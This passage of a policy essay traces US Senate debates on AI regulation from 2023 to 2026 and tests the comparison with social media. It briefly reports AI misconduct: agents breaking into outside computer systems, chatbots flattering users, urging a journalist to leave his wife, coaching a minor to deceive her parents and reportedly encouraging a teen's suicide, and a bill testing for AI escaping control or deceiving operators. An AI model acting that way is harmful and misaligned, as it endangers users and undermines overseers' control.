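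Marcus saw the danger of regulating too late in social media, where "many unfortunate decisions got locked in". Altman defended OpenAI's release policy by pointing to the opposite danger, of writing rules before the technology is understood. He said that releasing systems while they are still weak gives people and institutions time to find the systems' limits and work out what rules they need. But the same releases create paying customers and investors who will resist those rules later. Congress has faced both problems with social media, having written Section 230 before the large platforms existed and struggled to pass KOSA now that they are established.

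Klobuchar added a political reason to act quickly in July 2023, warning that delay could let the subject "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". Yet few senators wanted to act as early as they could. Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman and Montgomery did not support a pause, and even Marcus said he cared more about holding back deployment. Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker said "nobody's pausing".

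Marcus offered a way to reduce the conflict. A company could release a product to a million or ten million people before releasing it to 100 million, so that problems would appear while it could still withdraw the product. This requires less foresight than a licence based on laboratory tests. It would not help with a model that a single user could use to do catastrophic damage, which was the danger Amodei had described.

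### From licensing to testing

Blumenthal's end-of-year deadline passed without a bill that put the whole framework into law. Two years later, he and Hawley proposed a smaller measure. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, the framework's example of a model that should need a licence, took about a fifth of that.

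Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical settings that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for "adverse AI incidents", which include a system escaping human control, deceiving its operators or becoming a weapon for a foreign adversary. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, licensing requirements and a structure for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

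The bill would not create a licence, because a developer that cooperated fully could release a model however badly it had performed in testing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, nevertheless called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That fairly describes the bill's direction, since the department would have to recommend licensing requirements. The blog also noted that the bill provides no new funding, a mistake Blumenthal had warned against in 2023.

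Testing first makes sense as a response to ignorance because it would give Congress evidence before it chose permanent rules. The seven-year limit would also force the kind of review that Section 230 never had. The bill handles changes in technology less well. Graham had wanted an agency because Congress is slow, but if the energy secretary wanted to replace the computing threshold, the new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

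Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about the technology. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother innovation and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus either.

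### State laws and the preemption fight

State legislatures had meanwhile begun passing AI laws, and some members of Congress wanted to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without putting any federal rules in its place. Cruz promoted a Senate version that made federal broadband money conditional on states' compliance. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with him, then abandoned it, saying Congress could not block the states until it had passed federal laws such as KOSA and a privacy framework. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium.

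The margin exaggerates the agreement, since Cruz voted for removal only after the compromise had collapsed. But Blackburn's reason came directly from the comparison with social media. She did not object to federal preemption as such, and at the May 2023 hearing she had complained that Congress had never set a single national standard for online privacy. She argued that a Congress with that record should not stop the states from acting while it decided what to do.

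Supporters of preemption have a practical argument, which Marcus touched on in 2023. If Missouri and California imposed different rules on how a model works, a company might have to train a separate model for each state, at great expense. This is a reason to adopt one national standard, but it does not justify removing state rules before that standard exists.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot repeal those laws by itself. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws in exchange for a duty of care on AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models. Blackburn's objection has less force against such a draft because enforceable federal rules would replace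 the state laws, though how much less depends on whether the federal duty is as strict as those laws.

Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and tax office customer service, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

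### Voluntary promises again

While these bills waited, the companies made promises. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed the July 2023 White House commitments on the day of the September hearing. Blumenthal had called those commitments unenforceable. On 29 September 2026 Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a new accord. Under the accord, companies should adopt certain controls and audits, and each is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", Roll Call reported. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "empty declarations". There is no automatic penalty for breaking these promises, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as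 deception.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no licensing regime, no AI regulator and no compulsory testing of advanced models, and it had not preempted state AI laws in general. It had passed one notable law on a harm the framework singled out, the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored and Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. For this one kind of abuse, it creates the legal duty to respond that was missing when the mother in Graham's story called the company.

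## Whether AI is enough like social media for the comparison to hold

The Take It Down Act deals with AI and social media together because people use AI to make fake intimate images and social media to spread them. Most other harms are easier to assign to one technology or the other. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told senators that social media was the wrong model for AI because ChatGPT was a different kind of product and made its money differently. When Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with how the social media platforms had turned out, Altman replied "Me, either", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

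### The technology

Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Minnesota church. The draft directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, a fake address. Altman answered that it was "tempting to use the frame of social media", but that ChatGPT was a "single-player experience". One person asks for text, checks or changes it, and may then post it elsewhere. OpenAI could refuse some requests and watch for users generating tweets in bulk, but a false tweet would still need social media or some other channel to reach the public.

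The distinction matters for some rules. A law on how platforms rank or remove posts would have covered almost nothing in ChatGPT in 2023, because it had no followers and no feed. The distinction matters less for Klobuchar's example, since a chatbot can give a voter the wrong polling address without a social media platform being involved.

Marcus pointed to another difference, between "reproducing content and generating content". At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March 2026, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said that nobody would hold the post office responsible for the contents of a letter, but that a social media company behaves like a post office that opens the letter, likes it and sends it to 100 million people. To extend his comparison, a chatbot company writes the letter. That makes AI less like social media, but it strengthens the senators' case for liability, because the company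 can't say that someone else wrote the content.

The two technologies have also moved closer together since 2023, so Altman's phrase fits the industry now less well than it fit ChatGPT then. Elon Musk's AI company took over his social network, X, in 2025, and its chatbot Grok publicly replies to users there. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, complained at the March 2026 hearing that Grok had gone on "multiple antisemitic tirades" on X. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a scrolling feed of AI-generated videos.

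Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, compared the two technologies by the goals their systems learn. He told the July 2023 hearing that companies had given social media algorithms the wrong goal by training them to maximise clicks, and that the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He thought large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, posed a worse problem because nobody knows what goals they have picked up from imitating people.

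### The business model

Hawley feared that AI trained on personal data would end up "supercharging that war for attention" between platforms. Altman told him that OpenAI did not sell advertising, was not building profiles of its users, and would even like people to use ChatGPT less, because the company was short of chips. He gave much the same answer to Ossoff, who had warned that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their products to hold everyone's attention, including children's. Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads. "I wouldn't say never," Altman said, though he preferred subscriptions. Marcus expected closely targeted advertising to come to AI whatever OpenAI did.

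The shortage of chips was a weak assurance, because a company can buy more. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It said ads would not influence the chatbot's answers, advertisers would not see users' conversations, and it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Altman had kept the option of advertising open when Booker asked, so he broke no promise. But he had offered the absence of ads as a reason to treat OpenAI differently from social media companies, and that reason no longer applies to the users covered by the test.

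The promise about time spent is the most important of the three and the hardest for an outsider to check. Russell said he negotiated with a large platform for three years for access to its data, but the company withdrew at the end. An official at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, told him he was about the tenth person to report the same experience. Researchers studying chatbots could also be denied data unless they have a legal right to it.

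Companies without advertising also want to keep their customers. In April 2025, months before it introduced ads, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. So the better test of similarity to social media is whether a company profits when people become attached to its product, and a subscription business can do that as easily as one that sells ads.

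### The companies

Hawley's claim that AI involved "all the same players" was partly right in 2023. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, which was never a main target of complaints about social media. OpenAI and Anthropic had no social network. Hawley argued that the older companies had bought into the new ones, and he put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at close to 49 percent. Amodei said that Google controlled no seats on Anthropic's board and that the relationship was mainly about hardware. Training a model takes huge numbers of chips, and Google's investment came with a commitment by Anthropic to buy cloud computing.

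His answer shows that the concentration has a different cause. People stay on Instagram because their friends are there. A ChatGPT user can switch to a rival without persuading anyone else to move, but few companies can afford to build one. At the March 2026 hearing, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed making platforms interoperable, so that people could leave and take their contacts with them. That would make Facebook easier to leave, but it would not lower the cost of training a model.

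The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders thought AI could acquire a similar hold. In *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI that we made with social media*, published in March 2024, they named five features of social media that AI could come to share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. An assistant that has spent years learning someone's habits, for example, would be hard to give up. They accept the senators' comparison, but Section 230 isn't on their list. Their argument supports competition policy, rights over personal data and AI models developed by governments as a public alternative, none of which Hawley's proposed right to sue would deliver by itself.

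### Two witnesses who accepted the comparison

Marcus and Smith both told senators to learn from social media, but they disagreed about the lesson, and both drew their conclusions from the same incident. In February 2023, when Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to about 20,000 people, the chatbot urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife during a two-hour conversation. Smith told Hawley that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. He called this "fundamentally different" from social media because AI companies had both the ability and the will to make such quick repairs, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

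Marcus thought Microsoft should have withdrawn the product temporarily. He called its failure to do so a "wakeup call" and largely stopped writing about technical questions to work on policy. He concluded that outside review is needed before a mass release, because companies will not hold a product back themselves.

Marcus has the stronger argument. Social media companies can also change their software overnight, so Smith's distinction depends on AI companies being more willing to do so. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who sues social media companies on behalf of families, told the March 2026 hearing that internal documents showed employees raising alarms and executives refusing any change that would hurt profits or engagement. He has an interest in describing the evidence that way. But if he is right, the platforms lacked a reason to act, and Microsoft's quick repair of an embarrassing fault that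 made the front page does not show how it would handle a fault that was profitable.

Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, made a narrower comparison that does not depend on how alike the two technologies are overall. He said social media companies had invested too little in moderating posts in languages other than English, and he asked whether AI companies would do the same. Altman said GPT-4 worked well in many languages and that OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government on Icelandic.

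### Companion chatbots: a close fit

Marcus told the May 2023 hearing that My AI, the chatbot Snapchat had placed inside its social media app, had coached someone posing as a 13-year-old girl to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Parents, including Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, testified at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots that Hawley chaired on 16 September 2025. Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine said Adam had first used it for homework and then come to confide in it, and that it had gone on to encourage his suicide. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the death.

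These cases resemble the social media cases in most of the ways that troubled senators. The users are young, the product holds their attention by seeming to care about them, and their parents often cannot see what is happening. The main difference is that the words come from the company's own product rather than from a bully or predator, so better moderation of other people's posts would not have helped.

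Hawley and Blumenthal responded with the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell every user that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide, self-injury or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. "I'm done with 'trust us'," Blumenthal told the committee, citing the platforms' failure to regulate themselves. He warned that the bill was "not across the finish line" and that companies would send lawyers and lobbyists to fight it.

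The ban covers AI companions, while the criminal provisions apply to chatbots generally. Adam Raine was using a general assistant, which a company could argue falls outside the ban. Smith had defended letting an eighth grader use such a tool for algebra. To prove a crime, prosecutors would have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

Age limits are also hard to enforce. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told the March 2026 hearing that it was a fantasy to expect parents to protect children by adjusting settings, and he compared social media for young children to cigarettes, which have no safe version. Cruz agreed, and said he had once confiscated his 14-year-old daughter's phone for a month, but she had first moved the SIM card to another phone. Families should find a ban on AI companions easier to accept than one on social media, because a child who loses a chatbot does not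 lose touch with friends.

### AI agents: a poor fit

The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026, prompting Hawley to propose liability for reckless design, have much less in common with social media. Section 230 has little relevance to them, and an agent does not need to hold anyone's attention. It may harm a hospital that has never used the product, and may do so in an afternoon, whereas researchers took years to start measuring what social media did to teenagers.

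The 2023 witnesses who came closest to anticipating the problem were mostly not thinking about social media. Marcus was frightened by Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model access the internet and write code. Outside developers had built it within weeks of OpenAI letting ChatGPT connect to other services. Russell wanted to require a kill switch that would shut a system down if it broke into other computers or copied itself, and he wanted the government to recall systems that broke the rules. He compared the standard he wanted to the one for an aircraft's autopilot.

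Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was less worried. He said a model could do no harm unless somebody connected its output to something harmful, so for critical uses there should always be a person between the model and the action. His advice is sound, but companies sell agents because they can act without a person approving each step. The history of social media doesn't show which steps should need approval. Senators could learn from it only not to rely on companies' promises, a lesson they could have taken from many other industries.

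Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023) and argued that the choice among them influences which problems lawmakers notice and which remedies they consider. Senators also raised analogies other than social media. In his opening statement at the first hearing, Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, mentioned the commission Congress had set up to control the railroads. The social media comparison directed senators' attention to children, immunity and broken promises, which prepared them well for companion chatbots but poorly for agents.

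### Did the policy of the 1990s fail?

Hawley said Congress had handed social media to the biggest corporations thirty years earlier, but most of those corporations did not exist then. At the March 2026 hearing he called to mark thirty years of Section 230, Cruz said instead that Washington had deliberately chosen a "light-touch regulatory approach" in 1996 because lawsuits over what users wrote might have ruined young internet companies, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He wants similar restraint for AI. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

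Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the fullest case for this view. He calls the approach "permissionless innovation" and credits it to both parties. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead the development of online commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies, rather than European ones, went on to dominate the internet. Thierer concludes that Congress should take the same approach to AI.

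It is hard to say how much of the success Section 230 caused, because American start-ups also had more venture capital and a huge home market with one main language. The rules of the 1990s were not uniformly light, either. Under a copyright law Congress passed in 1998, platforms could lose their protection if they ignored a valid complaint, and YouTube and Facebook both grew up under it. Cruz himself complained that the companies had become "the new gatekeeper, the new speech police". He blames them for censorship and Hawley blames them for harming children, but both think light regulation ended with a few companies holding too much power.

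Two witnesses at the March hearing disagreed most clearly about Section 230. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a mistake. He said it settled who would govern the internet before anyone understood the industry. He also said the first such law often becomes the last, because it decides who has the power to resist corrections. He thought Congress would repeat the error if it blocked state AI laws without passing federal rules.

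Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, conceded that the law was "not even well written" but said she had seen no better alternative. Without it, she said, platforms would either delete anything risky or stop moderating altogether, and only the largest could survive years of litigation. She cited Veoh, a video site much like YouTube, which won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. That was a copyright case, so it shows what can happen to a small company under the weaker protection of the 1998 copyright law.

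Keller's best point against Carson is that the harm done under Section 230 does not prove that the internet would have been safer without it. Carson can reply that his warning about AI holds either way, because even if the immunity was right for message boards in 1996, Congress left it almost unchanged as the industry changed. The two are closer on AI than on platforms. Carson said Section 230 should not protect what a chatbot generates, because the company chooses the training data, tunes the model and releases it. Keller did not ask Congress to extend the immunity. She said that if Section 230 does not cover AI, as others had argued, ordinary tort law offers more flexible tools.

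Cruz's side still has one good argument from the 1990s. Section 230 protected companies that could not check every post, and an AI company cannot check every answer either. Strict liability for each false sentence might well drive small developers out of business. A duty to take reasonable care would threaten them less, because a company that had tested its product properly would have a defence.

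### The First Amendment

Keller told senators that the Constitution was a larger obstacle to regulating platforms than Section 230, which they often spoke of as the only barrier to a safer internet. Much hate speech and disinformation is lawful, so Congress cannot order platforms to remove it, and repealing Section 230 would not change that. Congress also cannot order platforms to show such material to fewer people, because the Supreme Court judges a burden on speech as strictly as a ban. She also cited a mid-twentieth-century case in which the Court refused to hold booksellers strictly liable for what they stocked, because fear of liability would lead them to stop selling lawful books too.

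This weakens the senators' account of social media, because Congress could not have banned some of the content they blamed it for. Bergman replied that the First Amendment had protected free expression for 205 years before Section 230 existed. Libel and the sexual grooming of children are also speech, but the Constitution does not protect them. He wanted judges to decide case by case which speech is protected, which they cannot do when Section 230 ends a case before they reach that question.

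Whether the same limits apply to AI depends partly on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Dally told senators in 2023 that it is, and that banning it would set a dangerous precedent. Carson said the output of systems like ChatGPT deserves no First Amendment protection. That goes too far, because it would let the government forbid chatbots to criticise the president, and people who use them to learn about politics would have no constitutional grounds to object. Bergman, who sided with Carson for most of the hearing, gave the more careful answer that AI output is sometimes speech and sometimes not.

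The GUARD Act will test the question if it becomes law, and Blumenthal told his colleagues they would "hear a lot about the First Amendment". Its disclosure rule looks safest, because courts generally let the government require companies to state plain facts about their products. The ban on sexually explicit chatbots for minors has support from a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court let Texas require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The general ban on companions is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and a company could argue that a friendly conversation deserves at least as much protection as a violent game. Congress would answer that it is regulating a product designed to make children dependent, whatever the product says. A law against AI agents that break into hospital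 computers would be much easier to defend, because breaking into a computer is not speech.
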